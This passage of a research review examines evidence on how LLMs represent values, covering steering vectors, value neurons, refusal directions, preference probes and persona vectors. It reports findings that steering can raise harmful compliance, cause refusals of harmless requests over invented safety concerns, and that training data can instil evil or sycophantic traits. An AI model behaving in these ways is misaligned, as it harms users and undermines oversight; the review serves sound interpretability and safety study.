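SAEs also can't represent a push away from a feature. Of the features active on Mayne and colleagues' examples, 51 percent were stronger on the texts that the method subtracts, but the encoder can only return zero for these. It may also activate a feature that is mostly absent from the texts. One feature was active on the non-corrigible texts and had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with a second feature, which was rarely active on either the corrigible or the non-corrigible texts. The steering vector pushed away from the first feature, so the encoder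 activated the second.

A recovery test that sends steering vectors through an encoder could therefore fail even for a vector that does represent its concept. SAEs also often lack entries for features the model has. Random baselines like Shukla's control for chance matches but not for these misses. The angles of nearly 90 degrees between the gradient-trained vectors and the concept features are stronger evidence, because researchers can compute them without the encoder. This evidence still depends on the dictionary having the right feature under the right label.

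Mayne and colleagues propose decomposing the two groups of activations separately and subtracting the results, which would avoid both problems with the encoder. Running Shukla's test this way would show how much of the failure comes from the steering vectors themselves.

### A concept or an answer letter

Many steering studies score a model by the letter it chooses, so a vector might succeed by making the model favour a letter. Gao, Peng and colleagues tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (August 2026), using NormBank, a collection of situations in which people have labelled behaviours as taboo, normal or expected. They built vectors from questions in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept each vector fixed and changed what the letters meant.

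Suppose a vector is meant to move answers from taboo to expected, and the new question lists expected as A, taboo as B and normal as C. A vector that follows the meaning will now favour A over B, while one that follows the letters will still favour C over A. The table shows changes in log odds, averaged over four models and three such contrasts, after the researchers subtracted the average effect of five random vectors of equal length. A change of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20.

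| Meanings of A, B and C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

In the original format, the vectors appear to control very well what the model treats as acceptable. In the other five formats, the letter effect stays large, but the meaning effect nearly disappears or reverses in three of them. Comparison with random vectors alone would not have revealed this, because the vectors had a strong and specific effect, though not the intended one.

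Gao and colleagues traced the effect to a small part of each vector. They used gradients to find up to 16 directions that most affected the choice between letters. The component along these directions made up 15.4 percent of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3 percent of the letter effect. The rest of the vector kept 1 percent. The effective component has a cosine of about 0.39 with the full vector, so these measurements from real models resemble the example of (2, 0, 0) and (2, 5, −3). The letter effect almost vanished when the researchers took the vectors from the end of the situation's description, before the model had processed the answer options.

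The results differed on Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday actions rated as bad, ok or good, where the meaning effect was positive and larger than the letter effect in all five changed formats. On a third task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the letter effect was larger in three of the four models and the meaning effect was larger in Qwen. The results on the two moral datasets may differ partly because the researchers steered middle layers on Social Chemistry but later ones on NormBank. When they compared layers on NormBank, the letter effect exceeded the meaning effect only in the later ones.

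A steering vector can also affect multiple-choice answers and free text differently. Gao and colleagues took published vectors for two Llama-2 models and had three language models judge the written answers. The refusal vector had strongly shifted multiple-choice answers but did not increase refusals in free text. The vector for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, slightly lowered the multiple-choice score but clearly increased flattery in free text.

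If a study randomises which letter stands for the value when building the vector, the vector is less likely to just promote one letter, because the letters mostly cancel out in the average. Similarly, on questionnaires with ratings from 1 to 5, a vector that just makes high numbers more likely will look like a value vector unless some questions are worded so that a low rating expresses the value.

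### When steering fails

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They built each vector from 200 examples and had GPT-4.1 score from 0 to 100 how well the answers showed the behaviour. As a baseline, they prompted the same model to show the behaviour.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as agreeableness | 90.8 | 87.9 |
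| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak infer that steering can strengthen dispositions but can't supply knowledge. The ranking may depend on the settings, because when they varied the steering strength, persona types reached higher peaks than personality traits. The result for public figures matters most here, because steering largely failed to make the model imitate Marie Curie even though it already had what it needed to imitate her well when told to.

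Daniel Tan and colleagues (2024) found many other behaviours that they could not steer at any layer or strength, and some for which the vector had the opposite of the intended effect. The evidence appears to conflict on whether we can predict which vectors will fail. Bas and Novak found no correlation (−0.05) between a vector's success and the size of the difference between its two groups of examples. Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) studied 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that better separation between the groups predicted reliable steering.

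The two probably measured different things. Braun measured the distance between the groups relative to the spread within them. If two groups have means 4 units apart and a standard deviation of 4, a threshold halfway between them classifies 69 percent of examples correctly. If the means are 1 unit apart and the standard deviation is 0.25, it classifies 98 percent correctly, so the direction is much clearer even though the raw difference is a quarter as large.

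Braun's other predictor was how well the individual examples agree. Suppose helping family shifts a model's activations by (0.2, 1) and helping colleagues shifts them by (0.2, −1). The average is (0.2, 0), which has a cosine of only 0.2 with either shift. This vector would steer badly, even though the model represents both kinds of help distinctly. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly. He also compared seven ways of wording the examples. The resulting vectors had clearly different directions but worked about equally well, as we would expect from the non-identifiability argument.

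The most direct evidence that steering can fail because of the method comes from an MIT study, *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026). The study used 512 concepts, including fears, moods, personas and fields of expertise. To build a vector, the researchers put an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" before half of their prompts and compared the activations with those for the other half. Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which mark the start of the assistant's turn, and the researchers could take the activations at any of them.

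The choice of token had a large effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering worked for 75 percent of the fears with vectors from the first of the four tokens, but for only 10 percent with vectors from the third. For moods, the first token gave 73 percent and the third 99 percent. An earlier study had used the third token throughout, which steered 49 percent of all concepts.

Davarmanesh and colleagues instead chose, at each layer, the token with the highest attention to the added instruction, which raised the success rate to 78 percent. They also replaced the yes-or-no label on each example with the amount of attention, and steered only the layers where that attention was unusually high. The full method steered about 95 percent of the concepts, including well over 200 that had looked unsteerable, without any change to the model.

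Failing to steer a model toward a value is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. Suppose we start with even odds that a model represents a value, and that steering never works when it doesn't. If the method works for half of the concepts a model represents, one failure raises the probability of absence to 67 percent. With a success rate of 95 percent, one failure would raise it to 95 percent. But that success rate comes from concepts that a one-line instruction can bring out, and the method needs such an instruction to build its vectors. Nobody knows the rate for a dormant value whose trigger is unknown. It is also doubtful that steering never works when the model doesn't represent the value, since later layers may respond to a direction that the model never uses by itself.

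Steering can fail when a value is already strong, because adding the vector barely changes a choice that is nearly certain. Subtracting the vector would be more informative in this case.

### Controls for a convincing study

Suppose a researcher claims that a vector is a model's representation of benevolence and that it affects the advice about the bonus. The easiest control to add is a set of random vectors of equal length. With 19 of them, a value vector that was no better than random would have the largest effect one time in 20. The random vectors need the same tuning as the value vector, so if the researcher tries 32 layers and reports the best, each random vector should get its best layer too. Gao and colleagues also used random vectors with a matching covariance in part of their study. These are a harder test because most of a fully random vector's length may lie in directions the model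 hardly uses. Vectors for unrelated concepts, such as formality, would show whether steering toward any concept makes the model recommend sharing.

The answer format should change between building the vector and testing it, by swapping the letters, rewording the options and letting the model answer in its own words. A benevolence vector should make the model more likely to share in every format, and more likely to refuse a request or keep something back when that is the benevolent choice.

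Addition should be combined with ablation, which removes a direction from the activation. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, give the standard formula,

*h*′ = *h* − (*d* · *h*)*d*,

where *d* is the direction with length 1. In the earlier toy model, the activation (2, −1) has a reading of 0.4 along the benevolence direction (0.6, 0.8). Removing it gives (1.76, −1.32), and the probability of "share" falls from 27 to 21 percent. The unsteered model was therefore using that component. If the reading had been zero, ablation would have changed nothing, however well the vector worked when added.

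Ablation can also distinguish vectors that addition cannot. Suppose the model's natural activation and *J* are both (1, 0, 0). Removing the direction of (2, 0, 0) lowers the score by 1, but removing that of (2, 5, −3) lowers it by only 0.1. Real activations also contain other features, which can distort a single comparison, so researchers need to average over many inputs. They should also set the component along the direction to its average on ordinary text instead of to zero because, as Mayne and colleagues' work shows, that component can be large whatever the text is about. Removing all of it would disturb much more than benevolence.

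The researcher must also show that the direction is active without steering. Its reading should rise on ordinary requests in which someone's welfare is at stake and stay low on texts that are merely polite. Ablation is most informative on the inputs with the highest readings. As with dictionary entries, ablation on other requests can then show that a representation was dormant on the bonus question, which steering alone can't establish.

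These natural readings also show how strong a push can reasonably be. Vu and Nguyen note that activations grow longer from layer to layer, so a push of a given size may be strong in an early layer and weak in a late one. In *Why Steering Works* (2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues found that the preference for a concept grew almost in proportion to the strength at first and then levelled off, while the model became less able to produce a sensible answer of any kind. They attribute the decline to activations leaving the region that the later layers learned to handle.

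A score that only compares two answers can improve even when both become unlikely. Suppose the model initially gives "share" a probability of 0.3 and "keep" 0.6. Strong steering might lower these to 0.02 and 0.01. "Share" is now twice as likely as "keep", which looks like success, but 97 percent of the probability is on other outputs. Researchers should report the total probability of both answers and keep the steered reading within the range that the unmodified model reaches on ordinary text.

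## Evidence from model components on whether values form circuits

If removing the benevolence direction makes a model less likely to recommend sharing a bonus with a colleague, its advice depends on something along that direction. Benevolence forms a circuit only if some components write this signal when the request mentions the colleague's work, others read it and make "share" more likely, and disabling either group changes the advice.

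Amplifying a component is a weaker test than disabling it, because a neuron that normally has no effect on the advice may still change it when an experimenter multiplies the neuron's activation by seven.

### Unprompted and prompted values

Han and colleagues looked for the neurons that write Schwartz's ten values, starting from their two vectors for each value. Both vectors use activations averaged over all the tokens of an answer. The "intrinsic" vector comes from answers given without instructions, and the "prompted" vector comes from answers given under a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. The system prompts came from five templates, each with 100 wordings of the value's definition. GPT-4o-mini judged whether answers expressed the value, and it agreed with human annotators 91.5 percent of the time on a sample of 300.

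The two vectors for a value lie in a plane. Han and colleagues use singular value decomposition to find the direction in this plane along which the vectors have the most combined squared length, and call it the shared axis. The perpendicular line captures how the vectors differ. Its two opposite directions are the intrinsic-unique axis and the prompted-unique axis, so a neuron that writes towards one writes away from the other.

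For example, let the intrinsic vector be (0.8, 0.6) and the prompted vector (0.8, −0.6). The shared axis is (1, 0), and the unique axes are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The published formula does not scale the vectors to equal length, so their lengths affect the result. If the prompted vector were twice as long, the shared axis would lie within 5 degrees of it, and most of what counted as "shared" would come from the prompted vector.

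To find value neurons, they project each neuron's output vector onto the plane and keep the 15 percent with the longest projections. A neuron belongs to an axis if its projection lies within 30 degrees of it. For example, a neuron with a projection of (0.05, 0.02) counts as shared because it lies 22 degrees from the shared axis. A neuron with a projection of (0.03, 0.03) is too far from any axis to belong to one.

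Selecting a fixed percentage of neurons would yield some even in a model with random weights, but random output vectors would fall near the three axes equally often. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, shared neurons outnumbered both kinds of unique neuron at every threshold the researchers tried, so their larger number is probably not an artefact of the selection.

The table shows how much Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores for the target value changed with steering, averaged over the ten values and five languages. Schwartz developed the questionnaire, and GPT-4o scored the free-form answers. For the last two rows, the researchers removed each vector's component along the other vector before steering.

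| Vector | Questionnaire, 6-point scale | Free-form answers, 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic without the overlap | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted without the overlap | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the prompted vector contains extra information that makes it steer better. When the overlap between the two vectors is removed, the prompted vector keeps 73 percent of its effect on the questionnaire, and the intrinsic vector keeps 27 percent. In free-form answers, however, both keep about half. The extra information may therefore help the model give the requested rating more than express the value. The researchers also used the same questionnaire to choose the steering layer and strength, which favours high scores on it.

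The vectors affected more than self-description. In MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that records how often a player seeks power, the intrinsic power vector raised power-seeking by 6.6 percent and the prompted one raised it by 11.3 percent. Both benevolence vectors lowered it by about 3 percent.

Multiplying the activations of the shared neurons in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by seven raised questionnaire scores by 1.44 on average, compared with 0.86 for the prompted-unique neurons and 0.39 for the intrinsic-unique ones. Doubling the activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the same order with smaller gaps. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, doubling them lowered the average score by about 0.4 for all three kinds. Amplifying the selected neurons can thus change how the two larger models express values, but it doesn't show that the neurons are necessary for expressing them.

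### Diversity and compliance

Han and colleagues also attribute different roles to the components unique to each vector. Intrinsic steering produced more varied text than prompted steering, with 36.2 percent of two-word sequences distinct in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 34.2 percent. When steering toward achievement, frequent words included "work" and "project" with the intrinsic vector, and "achievement" and "goals" with the prompted one. Removing the overlap between the vectors widened the gap in Qwen to 40.2 against 20.3 percent, but the gap in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was much smaller, at 39.5 against 36.9 percent.

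The researchers infer that the intrinsic-unique part (the intrinsic vector without its overlap) promotes diversity, but it may instead just reduce it less. They found that answers were already more varied without a value instruction than with one. The intrinsic-unique part has a weak effect on values, so it may leave much of that variety intact.

To study compliance, they subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted vector for each value. The ten differences had an average cosine of 0.48 with one another, so system prompts add something similar whichever value they name. Adding the average difference made models more likely to follow instructions that conflicted with their safety training. It also slightly raised accuracy on instructions to translate a sentence with a particular grammatical gender, from 40 to 45 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 46 to 52 percent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

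On a test of simple constraints such as length and format, though, the same vector cut Llama's accuracy from 30 to 15 percent, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved by only two points. Han and colleagues suggest that the vector changes how models use abilities they already have. A loss this large is hard to explain if the vector simply makes models more compliant, but the vector clearly contains more than values. Any study that extracts benevolence by telling a model to be benevolent may partly measure the model's tendency to follow instructions.

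### When a neuron serves several features

To see what the neurons respond to, Han and colleagues ran 50,000 excerpts of web text through each model and had GPT-4o-mini describe the ten excerpts that activated each neuron most. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 5.0 to 8.7 percent of the selected neurons had a recognisable connection to values, depending on the threshold.

Conformity and power have the same three top shared neurons. One responds to language about approval and caution, another to criticism, and the third to time intervals such as "daily" and "monthly". The top shared neurons for benevolence include one that responds to ideals such as dignity and justice and one that responds to terms from immunology.

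We would expect this if features are in superposition, since each neuron then helps to write many of them. If the output vector of the neuron with the projection (0.05, 0.02) has length 1, 99.7 percent of the vector's squared length is outside the value's plane. Multiplying the neuron's activation by seven also amplifies the part of its output outside that plane.

Neurons like this can together write a precise benevolence signal even though none of them is specific to benevolence. Suppose 100 of them are active at strength 1, and each has an output vector of length 1 with a component of 0.05 along benevolence. Together they add 5 units of benevolence. If the rest of their outputs point in random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, they add about √100/64 ≈ 0.16 units along any other given direction.

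"Value neuron" is therefore a fair name for a neuron that contributes to such a group, but it is misleading if it suggests the value is stored there. The group also has to be active at the right time. Output weights show where a neuron writes, but not whether it is active when a colleague has lost out or only when someone mentions immunology.

### Neurons chosen by their activity

In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method called ValueLocate to choose neurons by when they are active. The method uses Schwartz's four broad groups of values: openness to change, self-transcendence, conservation and self-enhancement. They used GPT-4o to help write 640 descriptions of people who hold a value or its opposite, along with 15,000 questions about everyday situations. The models answered the questions while adopting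 the outlook in a description.

For each neuron, the researchers added up its activations over the tokens of a prompt and recorded how often the total was positive. If this happened on a share *p*₊ of prompts describing the value and *p*₋ of prompts describing its opposite, the neuron's score is

δ = *p*₊ − *p*₋.

A neuron counts as supporting the value if δ is at least 3 percentage points and as opposing it if δ is −3 points or lower. For example, a neuron that is positive on 52 percent of the first set and 48 percent of the second counts as supporting.

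This is a weak criterion. If each set has 3,750 independent prompts, a neuron that is positive half the time regardless of the description has about a 1% chance of passing. Neurons that are nearly always or nearly never positive are less likely to pass by chance. The score also ignores how strongly a neuron is active, and the selected neurons may respond to the wording of the description or to the task of playing a character.

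In Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 0.4 percent of the 14,336 neurons in each layer passed the threshold. For all four groups of values, most of these neurons were around layer 15 of 32. Su and colleagues take this small number as evidence that a few neurons strongly influence value orientation, but the number depends on the threshold, which they chose because lower ones damaged the text. Han and colleagues' method starts with 15 percent of neurons by design, so neither figure measures how much of a model is devoted to values.

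Su and colleagues then edited the neurons while the model answered without a value description. To strengthen a value, they set positive activations of the opposing neurons to zero and multiplied those of the supporting neurons by 1 + 2δ. A language-model judge then scored Llama-3.1-8B's answers 4.68 out of 5 for openness to change and between 4.08 and 4.60 for the other groups. Editing neurons chosen by three other methods gave scores between 3.65 and 4.42. Reversing the edit lowered the scores, and editing equal numbers of random neurons had little effect.

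By this formula, a neuron with δ = 0.05 becomes only 10 percent more active, while an opposing neuron can lose its whole activation. Zeroing the opposing neurons may therefore cause most of the change, which would make it better evidence of dependence than amplification is, but the results can't confirm this because the two edits always occur together. The random control may also be a weak comparison, since random neurons mostly have δ near zero and the formula would barely change them unless they received the value neurons' multipliers.

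To show that values form circuits, researchers need to test simple deactivation, which Su and colleagues reject as meaningless for value neurons. If zeroing only the supporting neurons made the model less likely to recommend sharing a bonus, without making its answers worse in general, that would show that its advice depends on them. An ordinary request for advice would be more informative than Su and colleagues' unprompted test, which still told the model to imagine being a real person.

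### Refusal as a better-mapped case

Neither of these studies traces a value signal from the neurons that produce it to the components that turn it into an answer. Researchers have made more progress with refusal, which is easier to study because models tend to refuse in a few stock phrases. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that a single direction could control refusal in chat models.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied which components carry the effect of an added refusal vector to the output. They treated each of three models as a network of edges, each connecting the output of one component to the input of a later one. For every edge, they estimated how much the choice between the steered and unsteered next token would shift if only that edge carried its steered activation. They then steered the model but kept all but the most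 important edges at their unsteered values.

Circuits containing between 8 and 11 percent of the edges were enough to recover 85 percent of the steering effect (900 of 8,790 edges in Gemma 2 2B). The remaining edges recovered almost none of it, and random sets of edges twice as large as the circuit recovered less than 10 percent.

The analysis was repeated in two models with vectors obtained by two kinds of training. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but a circuit found with one vector worked almost as well for the others. Different steering vectors can therefore produce the same behaviour through largely the same model components. This might also be true of two benevolence vectors that point in different directions.

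Cheng and colleagues also separated two functions of attention. Attention scores determine which earlier tokens a position takes information from, and attention values determine what information it takes. Keeping all the scores as they were without steering reduced the steering effect by only 9 percent on average, but doing the same to the values reduced it by 64 percent. Within attention, the vector therefore mostly changes what information is carried forward rather than which tokens it comes from. Removing the vector's direct input to the MLPs reduced the effect by 45 percent.

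These experiments identify components that read the refusal signal and show that the steering effect depends on them. They don't show which components write the signal on an ordinary request, because the researchers added it themselves and considered only components from the layer where they added it onwards. The same tenth of the edges might also carry vectors for other concepts, such as politeness or benevolence, which a comparison could test.

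Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. Activations at the end of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model responded wrongly, while those at the last formatting token grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. For example, a model could refuse a harmless question about how to "kill the lights" even though its activations at the end of the question resembled those for other harmless requests.

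The directions for harmfulness and refusal had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either one could make models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to promote words of refusal without changing the model's judgment of harm.

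A value could have the same structure. A model might represent the colleague's loss at the end of the bonus request and the recommendation to share at the start of its answer. Vectors averaged over whole answers, like those of Han and colleagues, would combine the two representations. Someone who found only the representation of the recommendation could mistake a habit of generous wording for concern about the colleague.

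Refusal also provides a possible example of suppression. When Zhao and colleagues trained models further on examples of compliance, the models refused less, but their activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones almost as well as before. The models still computed harmfulness, but the result affected their answers much less. The study examined directions and token positions, so it doesn't identify the components that connect the harmfulness judgment to the refusal.

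### Are values stored as circuits?

| Study | Components that write the signal | Components that read it | Effect of disabling them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, ten values | Partial: neurons with suitable output directions | Not located, though later layers respond to the vectors | Not shown: the neuron tests amplify |
| Su and colleagues, four groups of values | Partial: neurons that respond to described values | Not located | Partial: zeroing combined with amplification |
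| Cheng and colleagues, refusal | Not studied | Located for an added vector | Shown for readers of that vector |
| Zhao and colleagues, harmfulness and refusal | Token positions only | Not located | Not tested for components |

The claim that values are "stored as an activatable circuit" is partly supported. Studies have found that changing the activity of selected neurons changes the values that models express, which supports "activatable". These studies don't test whether values form circuits, because none of them connects the neurons that write a value on ordinary requests to the components that use it.

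The evidence is even weaker for values that govern a model's own choices. Su and colleagues selected neurons while models played a character, and what Han and colleagues call intrinsic values are those expressed in the wording of an answer. A direct test would set the candidate benevolence neurons to zero on requests like the one about the bonus, then restore them and block the components that receive their output. If both changes made the model less likely to recommend sharing, and equal changes to other active components did not, the model would have at least part of a benevolence circuit.

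## Evidence from the model's own choices and character

Researchers can start with a model's choices and look for the part of its activations that predicts them, instead of naming a value and looking for it in the model. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did this with two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*.

### From choices to a preference vector

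Gilg and colleagues repeatedly had Gemma choose which of two tasks to complete. The 6,000 tasks came from real chats, collections of instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests and prompts that set values against each other. Without instructions about its character, Gemma defaulted to the one the researchers call the Assistant, and ranked a comic story about a television series near the top and advice on bribing employees near the bottom.

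They then computed a utility for each task, a number measuring how strongly the model favours it. They assumed that a task's appeal on any one occasion is its utility plus random noise. If the noise in the difference between two tasks has a standard deviation of 1, the model chooses a task whose utility is one point higher 84 percent of the time, and one whose utility is two points higher 98 percent of the time. They fitted the utilities to make the observed choices as likely as possible.

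Finally, they showed the model one task at a time and trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from the residual stream at the end of the user's message. They call the probe's weights the preference vector. On new tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the utilities in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When they left a topic out of training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

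A probe could predict the utilities well just by recognising a task's topic, since the Assistant likes most stories and dislikes most crimes. To test for this, the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder. A similar control would have helped in the comparison with Schwartz's circle. The second probe predicted the utilities less accurately than the first for both models, and the gap was wider on new topics. The control may still capture some evaluation, because its probe was trained on the same utilities.

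### Changing the preference but not the task

A harder test of the preference vector keeps the task the same and changes how much the model likes it. When an instruction told the model that it adored or hated a subject, such as cheese, the change in the probe's score for tasks about that subject correlated with the change in the model's choices at about 0.95 across all such subjects. The researchers also gave the model conflicting preferences, such as loving cheese but finding mathematics tedious, and paired them with a task that involved both, such as a mathematics problem about cheese. The correlation was still 0.88, even though the instructions didn't specify which preference should take priority.

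They then had the models play Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. They took 500 harmful requests and a harmless version of each, wrote an answer to each that did what the user asked, and read the probe at the end of the answer. The table shows Gemma's average probe score for the harmful versions minus its average for the harmless ones.

| Probe | Assistant | Evil persona |
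|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, the preference vector scored the harmful versions higher, while the encoder still scored the harmless ones higher. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the evil persona represents its preferred tasks with the same direction they found in the Assistant.

The encoder's score also moved, by 2.22 points compared with 5.67 for the preference vector, so the wording of the conversation may account for part of the change. The gap reversed only at the end of the answer in Gemma. It shrank without reversing at the end of the request in Gemma and at both positions in Qwen. The results with cheese held in both models, so they are better evidence that the direction follows preferences than the more striking result with the evil persona.

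### Adding the direction and removing it

To steer a choice between two tasks, the researchers added the preference vector at the tokens of one task and subtracted it at the tokens of the other. In Gemma, with the vector scaled to 6 percent of the average activation length, the model chose the task with the added vector with a probability of about 99 percent. Reversing the signs lowered that probability to about 1 percent. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

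The same direction had a broader effect on open-ended answers. Adding it raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 percent, and subtracting it made the model refuse some harmless requests because of invented safety concerns. The direction seems to represent willingness to comply more than moral approval.

Steering hardly worked in Qwen. The probability of choosing the favoured task changed by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, although the probe was slightly more accurate in Qwen. The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks, but much stronger steering didn't help. Qwen sends each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks, which the researchers suggest may weaken steering.

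Surprisingly, Gemma made the same choice as before in 98 to 99 percent of pairs after the researchers removed the direction, even at the layer where steering worked best. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75 to 96 percent the same. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its evaluation over many directions, so removing this one has little effect, while a random direction may overlap with several that it needs.

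The random directions may also overlap with a large component that is present in the activations for any text, and the probe has little reason to use that component. Setting each direction to its average value would help separate the two explanations. In either case, the experiment gives no evidence that Gemma's choices depend on the preference vector at its normal strength. The model writes preferences to this direction and responds when an experimenter changes them, but it evidently has other ways to reach the same choice.

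To find where the choice ends up, the researchers also ran the same two tasks in the opposite order, copied the activations at the end of the user's message, and pasted them into the original run. Pasting at a single layer between 28 and 34 reversed Gemma's choice more than half the time, but pasting at layer 24 or earlier, or at layer 35, almost never did. Steering on the tasks themselves worked at layers 17 to 26. Gemma therefore seems to evaluate each task where it appears in the prompt, then combine the results at the end of the message.

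Some of the copied information concerned only position. When the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks, pasting still reversed the choice 31 percent of the time, compared with about 84 percent when it contained the original tasks. Part of the apparent preference for a task is therefore a preference for its position, as with the answer letters that Gao and colleagues studied.

### The model or the character

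When a model recommends sharing the bonus, the preference may belong to the model itself or only to the Assistant.

Gilg and colleagues measured the utilities of six other characters in Gemma, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil persona. If the Assistant's probe could detect only the Assistant's preferences, its scores should match another character's utilities no better than the Assistant's own utilities do. The probe beat this baseline for all six characters. For the evil persona, its correlation was 0.24, compared with a baseline of −0.15. Adding the Assistant's preference vector also steered the choices of all six, and it could make the evil persona choose a helpful task. This is some evidence against the idea that the vector just makes the model follow its role more closely.

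But a correlation of 0.24 means that the probe explained only about 6 percent of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. The probes also still tracked much of what the character they were trained on valued. When the researchers trained a probe on one of the six characters and applied it to another, its scores correlated on average at 0.67 with the first character's utilities and only 0.43 with those of the character the model was playing.

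The evidence is mixed for characters that come from training instead of a prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the standard model's probe beat the baseline for all eleven trained characters. But after the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist, the Assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.05 with the Assistant's.

These results suggest that Gemma's characters partly share a way of marking options as attractive, and that the current character largely determines which options are marked. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a common set of preferences underneath the characters. Once they had accounted for the two characters involved, the scores resembled several other characters about equally, and the Assistant did not stand out. A common set might be expected if, as some researchers suspect, a single agent with its own preferences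 plays every character.

A paragraph describing Damien Kross is enough to make Gemma favour harmful tasks, so a preference for harm is dormant in the default model in the sense that the model can act out a character who has it. This does not show that the preference would ever guide the Assistant's choices. A researcher who asks whether a value is dormant or absent therefore needs to specify which character they mean.

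### Vectors for character traits

If preferences depend on the character, it would be useful to measure how the character changes. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (Runjin Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only a trait's name and a short description. An automated procedure writes prompts that bring out the trait or its opposite, and the model answers them. The persona vector is the difference in mean activations between answers that show the trait and answers that don't. Both groups of prompts tell the model how to behave, so the subtraction should cancel some of the general tendency to follow instructions that Han and colleagues found in their prompted vectors.

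The study covered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It focused on three traits, evil, sycophancy and hallucination (the tendency to make up facts), but also included politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Adding a trait's vector brought out that trait. Without steering, the reading along the evil vector tended to rise just before the model gave an evil answer, so it could serve as a warning.

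The vectors also tracked changes during training. The researchers built datasets that instil bad traits, though some of the datasets look fairly innocent. For example, a model trained on mathematics problems with wrong answers gave evil and sycophantic answers to unrelated questions. How strongly a dataset activated each vector predicted well which traits training on it would produce. The method also worked on a large collection of real conversations. Training on the samples it flagged as most likely to increase sycophancy did increase it, even after another language model had removed the samples that openly showed the trait.

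Two interventions suggest that the vectors capture part of what training changes, and that these results are more than correlations. Subtracting a vector after training reduced the trait but also made the model less capable. Adding the vector during training prevented much of the change, with little loss of ability. Suppose fitting the bad data requires the activations to move three units towards evil. Normally, training changes the weights to produce this shift. If the experimenter adds the three units instead, fitting the data requires little change to the weights, and the shift disappears when the experimenter stops adding the vector.

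A persona vector describes a style of behaviour, which may combine several values or none. Evil answers could come from a wish to harm people or from imitation of fictional villains, and either would increase activation along an "evil" vector. The method also can't show whether training has strengthened a character that the model could already play, although a "misaligned persona" feature found by comparing models before and after training suggests that training sometimes does this.

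### Desperation, calm and blackmail

A model's choices may also vary with its situation while its character stays the same. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) studies 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote short stories about characters who felt each emotion. The researchers then derived a vector for each emotion from the model's activations as it read the stories.

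Psychologists often arrange emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). The vectors had a similar arrangement, with related emotions close together. As with Schwartz's circle, a model could learn this arrangement from text. The later training that turned the model into an assistant made the "gloomy" and "reflective" vectors more active and the "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" vectors less active. Enthusiasm and exasperation differ in valence but are both intense.

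One test shows that the vectors respond to more than emotional words. In it, a user says they have taken some Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for advice. As the researchers raised only the dose, up to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. In another test, the model chose between pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64, such as being trusted with something important or helping to defraud elderly people. It tended to prefer activities that activated vectors for pleasant emotions, and adding such a vector while it read an option increased its preference for that option.

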